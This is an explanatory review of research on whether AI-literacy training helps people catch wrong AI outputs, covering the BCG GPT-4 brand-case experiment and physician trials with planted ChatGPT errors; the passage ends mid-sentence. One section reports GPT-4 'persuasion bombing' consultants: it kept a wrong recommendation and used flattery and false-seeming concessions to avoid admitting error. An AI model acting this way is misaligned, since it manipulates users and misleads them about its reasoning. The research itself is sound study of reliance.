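# Whether teaching users about AI failure modes improves their error detection

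## What users are taught and how error detection is measured

Large language models such as ChatGPT make recurring kinds of errors, known as failure modes. For example, a model may invent a source or miss the one detail in a patient's record that changes the diagnosis. Wrong answers often look just like right ones, so catching them is largely up to the user. Many institutions try to teach people to do this. Employers run courses, schools teach students about AI, and software companies print a warning under the chat window. Error detection means recognizing that a particular AI output is wrong. Whether teaching improves it is an empirical question, and a narrower one than whether people come away better informed, because someone can know that chatbots invent sources and still pass on an invented source.

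Policymakers are still promoting AI-literacy teaching. In November 2026, the Council of the EU announced conclusions on giving citizens of all ages the skills to engage critically with AI (*Equipping Europeans for the age of AI*, 2026). The measures are meant to reach schools, universities and vocational training (The Brussels Times, *EU calls for AI literacy at every level of education and work*, 2026). In the United States, a bipartisan think-tank task force asked for AI-literacy standards in public schools and money for workforce training (Elletson, *AI Education Standards, Training Needed, New Report Says*, 2026).

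Companies in the EU have a legal duty to do some teaching. Article 4 of the AI Act applies to providers, who develop AI systems and put them on the market, and to deployers, who use them at work. From 2 February 2025, it required both to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff, according to Interface's policy brief *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026). The European Commission then proposed dropping the duty on companies, but lawmakers kept a softer version, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Since 27 July 2026, providers and deployers must "take measures to support the development of AI literacy of their staff", but need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". In *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the European Parliament and Council of the EU justified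 the change by arguing that a strict duty would not suit every company and would burden small ones most. Stricter competence rules remain for people who oversee high-risk systems, though for stand-alone high-risk systems these obligations start only in December 2027.

The compliance requirements are fairly open. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *AI literacy* that companies need no standard course or certificate, though it recommends that they keep records and occasionally evaluate whether their measures have met their objectives. OKDIARIO's *ChatGPT entra en el foco de la normativa europea sobre alfabetización* reports that the Commission expects staff who use ChatGPT to write advertisements or translate texts to learn about specific risks, including hallucination, the confident production of false statements. But the Act defines AI literacy in terms of skills, informed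 deployment and awareness of risks, and does not explicitly mention catching wrong outputs. A company could apparently satisfy Article 4 with a course whose effect on error detection nobody has measured.

### Kinds of teaching

"Training" covers very different activities. The broadest is the AI-literacy course, which may be a page of text or many hours of lessons. AI literacy is knowledge of how AI systems work, what they can and cannot do, and how to use and judge them. A course can teach this well and still spend very little time on wrong answers. Researchers divide AI literacy into different parts. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, take a list for language models from earlier work. It consists of technical proficiency, critical evaluation of outputs, communication and prompt engineering,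 creative application, and ethics. Only critical evaluation is directly about noticing errors. The school framework from the European Commission and the OECD has four areas, "engage with AI", "create with AI", "manage AI" and "shape AI", according to The Brussels Times' *EU, OECD unveil AI literacy plan to redefine classrooms*. The Bundesnetzagentur's suggestions for the introductory stage of a company's training include the history of AI.

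Prompt engineering is the wording of requests to a language model so that it gives better output. If training in it works, users encounter fewer errors, but this is different from being able to spot the errors that remain. The training could even make users worse at detecting errors, if writing a careful prompt makes them feel that they have already done their checking.

A general warning is a message that the AI may make mistakes, with no indication of where. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) describe a persistent notice in the chat interface that encourages users to verify the model's answers. Warnings take almost no effort to add and reach every user, but even a user who heeds one has no more reason to doubt a wrong answer than a right one.

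A briefing is more specific. It tells people about a particular model's failure patterns, which are the kinds of task or input on which that model errs unusually often. For example, a hospital might tell its radiologists that their software often misses wrist fractures in children, so that they know which scans to check again. This information applies only to that model, and its successor may err on different cases.

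The last kind of training is practice with feedback, in which people judge a series of AI outputs and learn after each one whether it was right. They practise detecting errors, whereas the other kinds of training mostly teach them about AI. Researchers still have to test in each case whether people learn to recognise errors in general or only the kind they practised on.

Real courses combine these elements, which makes it hard to tell which one caused any improvement. Drawing on earlier research, Bo and colleagues distinguish two problems that training could address. People can rely on AI too much or too little overall (misreliance), or they can fail to tell when its advice is better than their own judgement (discrimination error). A general warning mainly addresses how much people rely on AI, while a briefing or a round of practice at least gives them some basis for judging when to rely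 on it.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance means accepting a wrong AI output, and its rate is the number of wrong outputs people accepted divided by the number of wrong outputs they saw. Under-reliance means rejecting a correct output, and its rate is the number of correct outputs people rejected divided by the number of correct outputs they saw. Appropriate reliance means accepting correct outputs and rejecting wrong ones.

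Neither the over-reliance rate nor the under-reliance rate means much alone. A person who rejects every AI output has an over-reliance rate of zero and an under-reliance rate of 100%, without detecting any errors. An experiment in which every output is wrong therefore cannot separate better detection from general suspicion, because participants have no correct outputs to reject by mistake.

The rates also depend on how researchers collect the answers. In a one-stage procedure, people see the question and the AI's advice together. In the two-stage procedure that Bo and colleagues used, people first answer alone, then see the advice and answer again. The researchers argue that the one-stage procedure gives people less reason to engage with the task and can artificially inflate over-reliance rates. But the two-stage procedure shows whether people favour their own answer or the AI's only when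 their first answer conflicts with the advice, so researchers who use it often count only those cases. The same rate may therefore describe quite different behaviour under the two procedures.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation instead of doing one's own checking. People sometimes use the term as a synonym for over-reliance, but researchers can count cases of over-reliance, and automation bias is one explanation for them. A physician who accepts an AI's wrong diagnosis may have skipped the check, or may have checked carefully and missed the error. The distinction matters for teaching because a reminder to verify might help the physician who skipped the check, but it offers little to one who checked and lacked the knowledge to see the error.

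### Suspecting, rejecting, replacing

To correct a wrong AI answer, a user has to suspect it, reject it, and replace it with a correct one. Users can fail at any of these steps. An employee may suspect a figure in an AI-written summary but leave it in because the deadline is in ten minutes. Another may reject the figure but recalculate it incorrectly.

People can also reject a wrong answer without suspecting an error, because some prefer their own work. Rejection is the easiest of the three steps to observe, and experimenters often have to treat it as the sign of detection. This is reasonable as long as they also count how often the same people reject correct answers.

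Final answers are a much poorer measure of error detection. Puppart and Aru gave school students maths puzzles along with ChatGPT's suggested solutions, and recorded separately whether students rejected each suggestion and what they answered themselves. Students rejected a wrong suggestion 69 times, but gave a correct answer in only 22 of those cases. Final answers alone would have missed the other 47 rejections. They can also overstate error detection, because a course that improves people's mathematics will improve their final answers even if they are no better at judging the AI.

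### A worked example

Suppose a user sees 100 AI answers, 20 wrong and 80 right. Before a course on AI failure modes, she accepts 10 of the wrong answers and rejects 8 of the right ones. After the course, she accepts 6 wrong answers and rejects 24 right ones. Whenever she rejects an answer, she solves the problem herself, and she gets 60% of those problems right.

| | Before teaching | After teaching |
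|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted, of 20 | 10 | 6 |
| Over-reliance rate | 50% | 30% |
| Right answers rejected, of 80 | 8 | 24 |
| Under-reliance rate | 10% | 30% |
| Right answers accepted | 72 | 56 |
| Problems she works out alone | 18 | 38 |
| Of these, solved correctly (60%) | 10.8 | 22.8 |
| Final accuracy | 82.8% | 78.8% |

After the course, the user caught four more errors, but her accuracy fell by four points. She would have scored higher, at 80%, if she had accepted every answer without reading it.

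Let *s* be the share of rejected problems that she solves alone. Each additional wrong answer she rejects adds *s* to her expected number of correct answers, because accepting it would have made her wrong. Each additional right answer she rejects subtracts 1 − *s*, because accepting it would have made her right. With *s* at 0.6, rejecting four more wrong answers adds 2.4 correct answers, and rejecting sixteen more right ones subtracts 6.4. The course would have made no difference to her expected score if she could solve 80% of the rejected problems, and would have raised it if she could solve more, so the same change in behaviour can help an expert and harm a novice.

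There is little sign that she got better at telling wrong answers from right ones. After the course she rejected 70% of the wrong answers, up from 50%, but also 30% of the right ones, up from 10%. Before the course, 10 of the 18 answers she rejected were wrong; afterwards, 14 of 38 were. She became more suspicious of right and wrong answers alike, so reporting only the fall in over-reliance would make the course look like a success.

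The example assumes that she solves the same share of problems whether or not the AI got them right, but the problems the AI gets wrong may also be harder for her. It also treats all mistakes as equally bad. Before the course, her 17.2 expected mistakes consist of 10 accepted from the AI and 7.2 of her own. Afterwards, the 21.2 consist of 6 from the AI and 15.2 of her own. If an accepted AI error does more than twice as much harm as one of her own mistakes, the course reduces total harm despite the lower accuracy. This could happen where the AI's errors are dangerous and her own are minor. Bo and colleagues likewise hold that which kind of error to prioritise depends on the task.

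### What each design can show

The most direct way to measure the effect of teaching is to assign people at random to a taught group or an untaught comparison group and give both groups the same AI outputs, some right and some wrong. Any difference in their over-reliance rates is then due to the teaching or to chance. Comparing their under-reliance rates shows whether the taught group just rejected more outputs overall, including correct ones. A small study can miss a real effect, and a test straight after the lesson can't show how long any effect lasts.

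Other researchers test the same people before and after a course, so each person serves as their own baseline. But scores can improve for other reasons. People get used to the task and to the AI's style, they may guess what the researchers hope to see, and the second set of errors may be easier to spot. Giving both tests to an untaught group would show how much of the improvement comes from these causes. Without such a group, a gain only suggests that the course worked.

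Another design trains every participant, then randomly assigns each to receive either sound AI advice or advice containing errors. Readers can easily mistake this for a test of training. Suppose trained physicians score 90% with sound advice and 70% with faulty advice. The twenty-point gap is good evidence that faulty advice harms physicians even after training, but it doesn't show how much the training helped, because the trial has no untrained group for comparison. Untrained physicians given the same faulty advice might have scored 50%, which would mean the course helped a great deal, or they might also have scored 70%.

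Many evaluations of AI courses never show participants a wrong output. Instead, they ask participants how much they have learned, how far they trust AI, or whether they intend to check its answers. Puppart and Aru, in addition to setting puzzles, asked students how far they agreed that they were now better informed about "how to use ChatGPT wisely". Agreement is evidence of how students felt about the lesson, but people may feel better informed without being any harder to mislead. Lower trust is ambiguous for the same reason as the user's behaviour in the worked example, because people who trust AI less may reject its right answers as well as its wrong ones. People who say they intend to check may not take the time to do so, and those who do may still miss the error.

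## Consultants given an overview of prompt engineering

In spring 2023, 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) took part in an experiment on working with GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model. Some received training before they used it and others did not, so the effect of the training can be tested by comparing the two groups. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues first reported the results in a 2023 working paper, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, and the peer-reviewed version appeared under the same title in *Organization Science* in 2026. On a task that GPT-4 tended to get wrong, the trained consultants answered correctly less often than the untrained ones, but the evidence that the training did harm is weaker than this difference suggests.

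### The jagged frontier

Dell'Acqua and colleagues use the phrase "jagged technological frontier" for the uneven limits of what AI can do. AI assistance can improve people's work on one task and worsen it on another that looks equally hard to a professional. At the time of the experiment, language models were good at generating ideas, but some failed at basic maths, which most people would expect a computer to get right. Someone who has seen a model do well on several tasks therefore can't assume it will do well on another that looks no harder.

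This complicates course design, because how hard a task looks is a poor guide to when people should doubt the model. The frontier also moves with each new model.

The experiment included one set of tasks inside the frontier and one case outside it. The researchers tested and revised drafts of the outside case until they had a problem that consultants could solve but GPT-4 would get wrong without a good deal of guidance, which they reported was difficult. Because they designed the case this way, the experiment can show how consultants cope with a wrong answer from GPT-4, but not how often they would get one in their ordinary work.

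### The brand case

The researchers randomly assigned 385 consultants to product-development tasks and 373 to the case outside the frontier. Everyone first did a similar task without AI to measure their ability. The researchers then randomly assigned the people in each group to one of three conditions: no AI, GPT-4, or GPT-4 with a "prompt engineering overview". All AI users had the same version of the model, from the end of April 2023. Participants had good reason to try hard, since their results counted towards their bonuses and BCG gave supervisors the names of those who finished in the top 20%.

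The case concerned Kleding, a fictional clothing company with separate brands for men, women and children. Consultants had up to 60 minutes to write a note of 500 to 750 words telling the chief executive which brand to invest in to increase revenue. They had a spreadsheet of each brand's financial results and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete and, on its own, supported one answer, but a careful reader would find details in the interviews that supported another. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) explains that GPT-4 processed the spreadsheet's figures correctly but missed the key information in the interviews. A consultant who checked only its arithmetic would not have found the error.

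BCG consultants who knew the solution marked each recommendation as correct or incorrect. Graders who did not know the solution scored the notes from 1 to 10 for clarity, coherence and persuasiveness.

| Brand case | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultants | 129 | 119 | 125 |
| Correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Average time, in seconds | 2,260 | 1,853 | 1,571 |
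| Average coherence score | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

Overall, 65% of the consultants with GPT-4 were correct, 19 percentage points fewer than those without it. BCG's own account, *How People Can Create—and Destroy—Value with Generative AI* (Candelon, Krayer and colleagues, 2023), reports the drop as 23% because it expresses the gap as a share of the unaided group's score. Even the consultants who had done best on the first task did 17% worse with GPT-4.

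Yet GPT-4 improved consultants' writing, even when they chose the wrong brand. Wrong notes written without it averaged 5.3 for coherence. After adjusting for consultants' backgrounds and earlier performance, the published article estimates that GPT-4 added 1.8 points to the wrong notes of untrained consultants and 1.4 to those of trained ones. A typical wrong note written with GPT-4 would therefore score about 7, above the average of 6.0 for correct notes written without it. A manager who judged the notes by how well they were argued would often have preferred the wrong advice.

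### Did the overview make consultants worse?

The trained consultants scored 24.5 percentage points lower than those without AI, a gap far too large to attribute to chance. But that gap combines the effects of GPT-4 and the training. Comparing the two groups that used GPT-4 isolates the effect of the training. In the trained group, 75 of 125 consultants were correct, compared with 84 of 119 in the untrained group, a gap of 10.6 points.

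The standard error of that gap, which measures how much it would vary by chance between experiments of this size, is

√(0.600 × 0.400 / 125 + 0.706 × 0.294 / 119) ≈ 0.061,

or about 6 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed gap. It therefore runs from about 1 point better with the overview to about 22 points worse.

The *p*-values in the published article are consistent with this, ranging from 0.082 to 0.095 depending on which characteristics of the consultants the researchers adjust for. If the overview had no effect, chance would still produce a gap at least this large in 8 to 10% of such experiments. By the usual 5% threshold, the experiment does not establish that training made people worse. The researchers found that their main results hold after correcting for testing many outcomes at once, but those results compare each AI group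 with the consultants who had no AI.

Candelon and colleagues write that the trained consultants did "considerably worse on average". This is true of the people in the experiment, but it leaves out how uncertain the effect of training is. They add that the result does not mean all training is ineffective.

The interval is more informative about benefits, which it almost rules out. If the overview had raised the share of correct answers by ten points, a result like this would have been very unlikely. The result should count as a failure for anyone who hoped a short course would protect consultants from GPT-4's mistake, whether or not the course also did harm.

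The evidence on time is stronger. Trained consultants finished almost five minutes sooner than untrained ones (*p* = 0.022). After the researchers adjusted for other differences, including how long each person took on the first task, the estimated gap grew to about six and a half minutes and became much harder to attribute to chance. On average, both groups stopped well before the 60-minute limit, so lack of time probably doesn't explain the errors.

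The overview helped on the tasks inside the frontier. Consultants answered 18 questions about developing a new shoe for a neglected market, with tasks such as proposing ideas, dividing the market into segments and drafting a press release. Graders gave the trained group an average of 5.86 out of 10, against 5.68 for the untrained group (*p* = 0.014). This gain is small compared with the effect of GPT-4 itself, since consultants without AI averaged 4.38. When footwear-design experts regraded the answers, the trained group was still slightly ahead, but with *p*-values between 0.05 and 0.07. The overview probably taught people to get somewhat better work out of GPT-4 on tasks it handled well, but there is no sign that it helped anyone notice the missing insight in the brand case.

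### What the overview taught

Both versions of the paper describe videos and documents that outlined and illustrated effective ways of using GPT-4. Candelon and colleagues describe a broader lesson of about 30 minutes, which they call "tell, show, and do". Consultants heard about best practices, saw an example of how to apply them, and then tried GPT-4 on the task they had just completed alone. The lesson therefore seems to have covered more than how to write prompts, which makes it more surprising that the consultants were no better at spotting errors.

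The lesson for the brand case also covered GPT-4's pitfalls. It included an example of the model failing at reasoning and cautioned consultants against relying on it heavily for problem-solving. This was more specific than a notice that AI can make mistakes, because it concerned the kind of work they were about to do. As Candelon and colleagues describe it, though, the caution was about problem-solving in general, and consultants still had to work out for themselves that the trouble was in the interview notes.

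The overview therefore combined prompt engineering, a warning, a demonstration and a little practice. These parts may have worked against each other, since teaching people to get the most out of a tool encourages them to use it, while a warning discourages use. The warning may have had no effect, or it may have helped a little while the rest of the overview did more harm. Distinguishing these possibilities would have required one group that received only the warning and another that received only the prompting lesson.

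The practice might also have increased consultants' trust in GPT-4 if they saw it do well on the first task just before it failed on the brand case. Tiredness could account for some of the difference too. The lesson added half an hour to a session that already took about five hours, and the untrained group had no lesson of equal length on another subject.

Candelon and colleagues also claim, too strongly, that even participants who had received the warning "did not challenge" GPT-4's output. They designed the case so that GPT-4's first answer would be wrong, yet 60% of the trained consultants recommended the correct brand. Most of them must have rejected a wrong answer, guided GPT-4 to a better one, or solved the case without depending on it.

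A rough calculation suggests that about 16% of consultants without the overview (1 − 0.706/0.845) and about 29% of those with it (1 − 0.600/0.845) adopted GPT-4's wrong answer. This assumes that GPT-4 always recommended the wrong brand, and that consultants who didn't adopt its answer had the same 84.5% chance of success as the unaided group. These assumptions are crude, because GPT-4 may sometimes have been right, and its analysis could have misled even people who then worked through the case themselves. But it seems likely that a substantial minority of the trained consultants accepted the wrong answer, rather than nearly all of them.

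### Why training might lead to fewer correct answers

Candelon and colleagues suggest that training made consultants overconfident in their ability to use GPT-4, which could explain the gap between the AI groups if the gap is real. This is plausible, especially if AI literacy raises people's confidence faster than their skill, but they offer it as a hypothesis and did not measure it.

Consultants may also have put in less effort. Dell'Acqua told MIT Sloan that people would "kind of switch off their brains and follow what AI recommends". The trained group's shorter working time fits this explanation. But accepting the wrong answer could also have shortened their work, since someone who adopts GPT-4's recommendation has less left to do. The researchers randomised the training but not the working time, so they can't show that the same consultants would have found the right brand if they had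 worked longer.

The overview also did not make people hurry in general. On the product tasks, the trained group took about four minutes longer than the untrained group to reach the final question, although this difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.14).

Better prompts might also produce more convincing wrong answers, though the coherence scores offer little support for this. Many participants told Candelon and colleagues that they found GPT-4's rationale very persuasive, although the model had generated it after the recommendation, not as the basis for it. A consultant who had learned to ask for a well-structured argument might get a better case for the wrong brand. But among people who chose the wrong brand, the trained group's notes scored slightly lower for coherence than the untrained group's, a difference well within chance (*p* = 0.53). The trained group scored clearly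 higher only among people who chose the right brand, by about 0.8 points (*p* = 0.007). These scores are an indirect test of how convincing GPT-4's replies were, because the graders read only the consultants' finished notes.

Trained consultants may simply have copied more from GPT-4. In an appendix to the working paper, Dell'Acqua and colleagues compared each submitted answer on the product tasks with the most similar reply from GPT-4. They counted the character edits needed to turn one into the other, divided by the length of the longer text, and subtracted the result from 1, so a score of 1 means an exact copy. Average scores clustered around 0.87, which a person could reach by changing a few words. The trained group tended to copy more than the untrained group.

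The researchers give two possible reasons. Trained consultants may have used better prompts to refine the replies until they needed little editing, or training may have made them trust GPT-4 more and rely on its judgement instead of their own. On the product tasks, copying was usually a good decision, because answers that departed further from GPT-4's draft tended to receive lower grades. Copying would have hurt performance on the brand case. But these scores come from different consultants doing different tasks, so they don't show whether the overview led to more copying when GPT-4 was wrong.

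### What happened when consultants challenged GPT-4

A warning is only useful if people know how to act on it, and the obvious response is to question the chatbot. Walsh, in *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, describes a study by Steven Randazzo and colleagues of 72 BCG consultants who tried to validate GPT-4's suggestions on the brand case. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts. The consultants asked for clarification, demanded justifications and pointed out problems.

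GPT-4 often responded by arguing harder for its original recommendation. At first its replies contained more statistics and other supporting information. When consultants pressed further, it apologized, flattered them and assured them of its effort, but kept the same conclusion. If they persisted, it used a wider range of persuasive techniques, including claims to credibility, more elaborate logical arguments and attempts to build rapport. Randazzo and colleagues call this "persuasion bombing". Some replies included the words "You are correct in your assessment", which sound like a concession but did not necessarily mean the recommendation had changed.

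These exchanges suggest why a caution might fail even when people take it seriously. A consultant can question GPT-4 repeatedly and come away with more arguments for the wrong brand. Rereading the interview notes is a better check because they contain evidence that GPT-4 missed. The researchers therefore recommend that companies teach employees to recognise persuasive tactics and to check facts outside the chat. They also suggest asking the AI for neutral, academic answers and using separate AI systems to criticise its output.

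The study gives good reason to doubt that questioning a chatbot is an independent check, but it is weaker evidence for the recommended training. Randazzo and colleagues examined conversations in which consultants were trying to validate GPT-4's output. They did not randomly assign who would challenge it, so we can't tell how much the challenges affected the final answers. Testing their advice would also require comparing people who had learned to recognise the tactics with people who had not.

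Downes, who writes about education technology, objects that the study used a 2023 model and doubts that the business case has a "correct" answer. The model's age does limit how far the findings apply to current chatbots. His second objection is weaker, because the case's designers built it around a particular solution, and 84.5% of the consultants without AI reached it. That agreement doesn't rule out other brands as sensible investments, but it suggests that people who read the material carefully tended to reach the same conclusion.

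### How far the result extends

A correct recommendation, like any final answer, is only a rough sign of error detection. A consultant who gave one may have noticed that GPT-4 overlooked the interviews, solved the case before opening the chat, or used a better prompt and never seen a wrong answer. Candelon and colleagues say that prompting GPT-4 to think the problem through was a legitimate way to solve the case. A consultant who chose the wrong brand may have distrusted GPT-4 and then made their own mistake. Such mistakes can't explain most of the drop, since the great majority of consultants without AI solved the case, but they do mean that the percentage of wrong recommendations is not an over-reliance rate. Because the researchers chose the case to make GPT-4 fail, it can't show whether the overview also made people more suspicious of correct outputs.

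The published article describes its reliance on a single case outside the frontier as a limitation. All 244 consultants who used GPT-4 on the case faced the same trap. More participants would allow a more precise estimate of how the overview affected answers to this case, but would not show its effect on other failure modes, such as invented sources. Newer models may well solve the Kleding case, and their errors may be easier or harder to spot than this one was.

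The consultants were also unusual in that they were early in their careers at a highly selective firm. BCG strongly encouraged those in the AI groups to use GPT-4, and 97.6% of them did so at least once. A caution against relying on AI might have more effect in a workplace where employees feel free not to use it.

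## Physicians who completed a 20-hour AI course

Physicians in a 2025 trial in Pakistan had completed 20 hours of AI training, compared with about half an hour for the consultants, nearly all of whom used GPT-4. The physicians were free to ignore the AI's advice, but those who received partly faulty advice still made worse diagnoses than those who received sound advice. Because all the physicians had taken a course, the trial can't show how much the training helped.

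### Planted errors in three of six cases

*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the protocol of the trial, which ran from 20 June to 15 August 2025. The researchers reported the results in a preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, and later in *NEJM AI*. The 44 participants came from several medical institutions and took part in person or by video call. Their 20 hours of AI-literacy training covered what language models can do, prompt engineering, and how to evaluate AI output critically. According to the registry record in MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, participants needed at least 10 hours of instruction, including hands-on practice in prompting and evaluating content. Judging by these descriptions, this course dealt with error detection much more directly than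 the consultants' overview did.

Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes (short written descriptions of patients). For each one, they could consult a recommendation from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) as well as conventional diagnostic resources. The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to receive the original recommendations and 22 to receive a set with deliberate errors in three of the six. According to MedPath, they intended the errors to be "subtle yet clinically significant" and within the ability of trained doctors to identify. The cases came in random order so that nobody could guess which recommendations were faulty.

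Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. In each case, participants earned a point for each plausible diagnosis among their top three, and further points for findings that supported or opposed each diagnosis. They could also earn up to 3 points for proposing sensible next steps. The diagnosis they considered most likely counted most, earning 18 points if it was the best answer, 9 if it was reasonable and none if it was wrong.

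An earlier registration, AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), gave the best final diagnosis only 2 points. The heavier weighting makes the overall score largely a measure of whether physicians reached the right diagnosis. This change makes little difference to the main conclusion, because the researchers also reported results for the final diagnosis separately, and the gap there was even larger.

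| | Sound advice in all six cases | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 22 | 22 | |
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Score for top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 (−26.6 to −10.0) |

Both differences are far too large to attribute to chance, even with so few physicians. The unadjusted differences are somewhat smaller, at 11.6 and 14.4 points.

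Half marks for the top diagnosis must have been rare. If every answer had earned either full marks or nothing, scores averaging 76.1% would have a standard deviation of 42.6 points, and the reported figure is 42.5. Physicians therefore gave the wrong top diagnosis in roughly one case in four when half the recommendations contained errors, and in about one in ten when none did.

### How many physicians followed the errors?

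These averages understate the effect of the errors because three of the six recommendations were the same for both groups. If the groups did equally well on those three, the gap on the other three would be twice as large, or about 28 points on the diagnostic reasoning score and 37 on the top diagnosis, using the adjusted figures.

According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the other 30% were unaffected, and the 70% read the advice in every flawed case, then the planted errors lowered those readers' accuracy on flawed cases by about 52 percentage points (36.6/0.7). Using the raw scores, the drop is about 40 points. On either figure, many physicians read faulty advice and still reached the right answer.

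These estimates could easily be off, because the overall scores combine mistakes from accepting ChatGPT's wrong advice with mistakes from rejecting its sound advice. Physicians who caught one planted error may have become wary of sound advice on the next case. If so, some of the loss came from under-reliance on the unaltered cases.

Lower scores could also reflect a lack of useful advice as well as being misled. A physician who sees that a recommendation is wrong and works through the case alone will probably still score lower than a colleague who received a correct recommendation. Scores could therefore drop even among physicians who caught every error.

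Sound advice from ChatGPT seems to help these physicians a great deal, so it could plausibly account for part of the 14-point gap. In an earlier trial at the same university in Lahore, described below, physicians with similar training averaged only 42.6% without a language model. In the 2025 trial, doubling the adjusted gap puts the average on the flawed cases at about 57%. The two trials had different participants, and their cases may have differed in difficulty, so the comparison doesn't show that bad advice is better than none. But because the 2025 trial had no group that worked without advice, the gap can't be attributed entirely to physicians accepting what ChatGPT told them.

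Even so, some physicians very likely accepted the errors, since the errors were subtle and most participants read the advice. Counting how often a physician's wrong diagnosis matched the planted one would measure this more directly. The scores don't fully support the preprint's conclusion that faulty recommendations harm performance "by inducing automation bias," because a wrong answer doesn't show whether the physician checked the advice.

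### Did the training help?

The planted-error trial had no untrained comparison group, so it can't show whether the 20 hours of instruction improved error detection. It shows only that faulty advice still affected physicians after the training.

The earlier trial has the same limitation, although its result may look like support for training. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports on 60 physicians in Pakistan who took part between December 2024 and May 2025. All were trained to use language models, then randomly assigned to diagnose up to six vignettes with or without access to a language model. Of the 58 who finished, those with access averaged 71.4% and those without it 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points. Both groups took about ten minutes per case.

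According to the abstract, the trial underscores "the critical need for AI education". The 20-hour training included how to recognise when the AI is wrong, according to Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS), whose researchers led the work. In its account of the study's publication in *Nature Health*, LUMS concludes that training in critical evaluation is essential for safe use. The trial didn't test this advice, though it may be good. It compared access to the model with no access, and both groups had the same training, so training on its own can't explain any of the 27.5-point difference between them.

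The effect of the course is hard to isolate by comparing this trial with one in which physicians had no such training. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh and colleagues gave some of their 50 physicians access to GPT-4 and found no significant benefit, with scores of 76% with the model and 74% without it. Access helped the trained physicians in Pakistan far more, but they started from 42.6% and so had much more room to improve. The trials also used different models and participants. Any of these differences could explain why access helped more in Pakistan.

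In the Pakistani trial, the model working alone scored 11.5 points higher than the trained physicians who could consult it. Some of these physicians must have rejected good advice, failed to ask for it, or asked in a way that produced a weaker answer. A course that encourages physicians to be critical could make them more likely to reject good advice, but testing this would require a comparison with untrained physicians.

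Yet physicians outscored the AI in 31% of cases. Qazi told LUMS that these cases involved "red flags, contextual factors, which the AI seems to have missed". Red flags are signs that a patient may have something serious. This is the most encouraging evidence from either trial because researchers had not planted the AI's mistakes, but it is indirect evidence of error detection. A physician who noticed a red flag in the vignette could have outscored the AI without recognising that its answer was wrong, and some physicians would outscore it on some cases by luck.

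### Would any wrong advice have done the same?

Another objection to the planted-error trial is that wrong information ordinarily affects reasoning in a similar way. Physicians might have made just as many mistakes if a colleague, a referral letter or a mislabelled test result had pointed to the same wrong diagnosis. On this view, the trial's result was presented as a problem with machines but reflects a familiar weakness in human reasoning.

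Gaube and colleagues gave physicians advice that was all written by people, but labelled some of it as coming from an AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports that inaccurate advice made the physicians' judgements significantly worse whichever label it carried. The review *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging in the diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease?* describes an experiment in which physicians accepted correct diagnostic suggestions more readily than they rejected incorrect ones. A physician who has just read a plausible diagnosis may more easily notice the findings that fit it, wherever the suggestion came from.

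The planted-error trial provides no evidence to the contrary, because all the advice came from ChatGPT. To isolate the effect of the AI, the researchers would have had to give another group the same faulty recommendations under a colleague's name, and even that would test only the effect of the label. Language models might also mislead people by writing fluent, assured text that sounds more certain than it should. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes this as plausible but reports that none of the studies it identified had tested it directly.

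The objection succeeds against the claim that physicians deferred to ChatGPT because it was a machine, but not against the practical worry about misdiagnosis. Even if a colleague's mistake would have had the same effect, the patient still has the wrong diagnosis, and a hospital that installs a chatbot adds a new source of advice and errors to many consultations at once.

If the objection is right and physicians struggle with wrong suggestions of every kind, lessons on how language models work may not address the problem. Physicians may benefit more from habits that apply to any suggestion, such as writing down their own diagnosis first or looking for findings that don't fit, and medical knowledge may matter even more.

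A study of radiologists partly supports this last point. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Experience was associated with better accuracy mainly when the suggestion was wrong, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of those mammograms wrong. Because experience was not randomly assigned, other differences between the radiologists could have contributed.

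### A traffic light beside each recommendation

In their next trial, Qazi and colleagues added information to the screen on which physicians read the advice, rather than trying to improve the course. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint from June 2026, reports the results. The researchers randomly assigned 72 AI-trained physicians to see recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 either alone or with two cues. Everyone again had six vignettes, but this time both groups received deliberate errors in three of them. This design is better for testing protection against errors because both groups faced the same ones.

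The first cue was a statement of ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets, shown at the top of the panel to remind physicians that the model was fallible. The second was a rating of the particular recommendation, with a number and a coloured light. The registry record, in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, describes how the researchers produced it. Three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average determined the colour:

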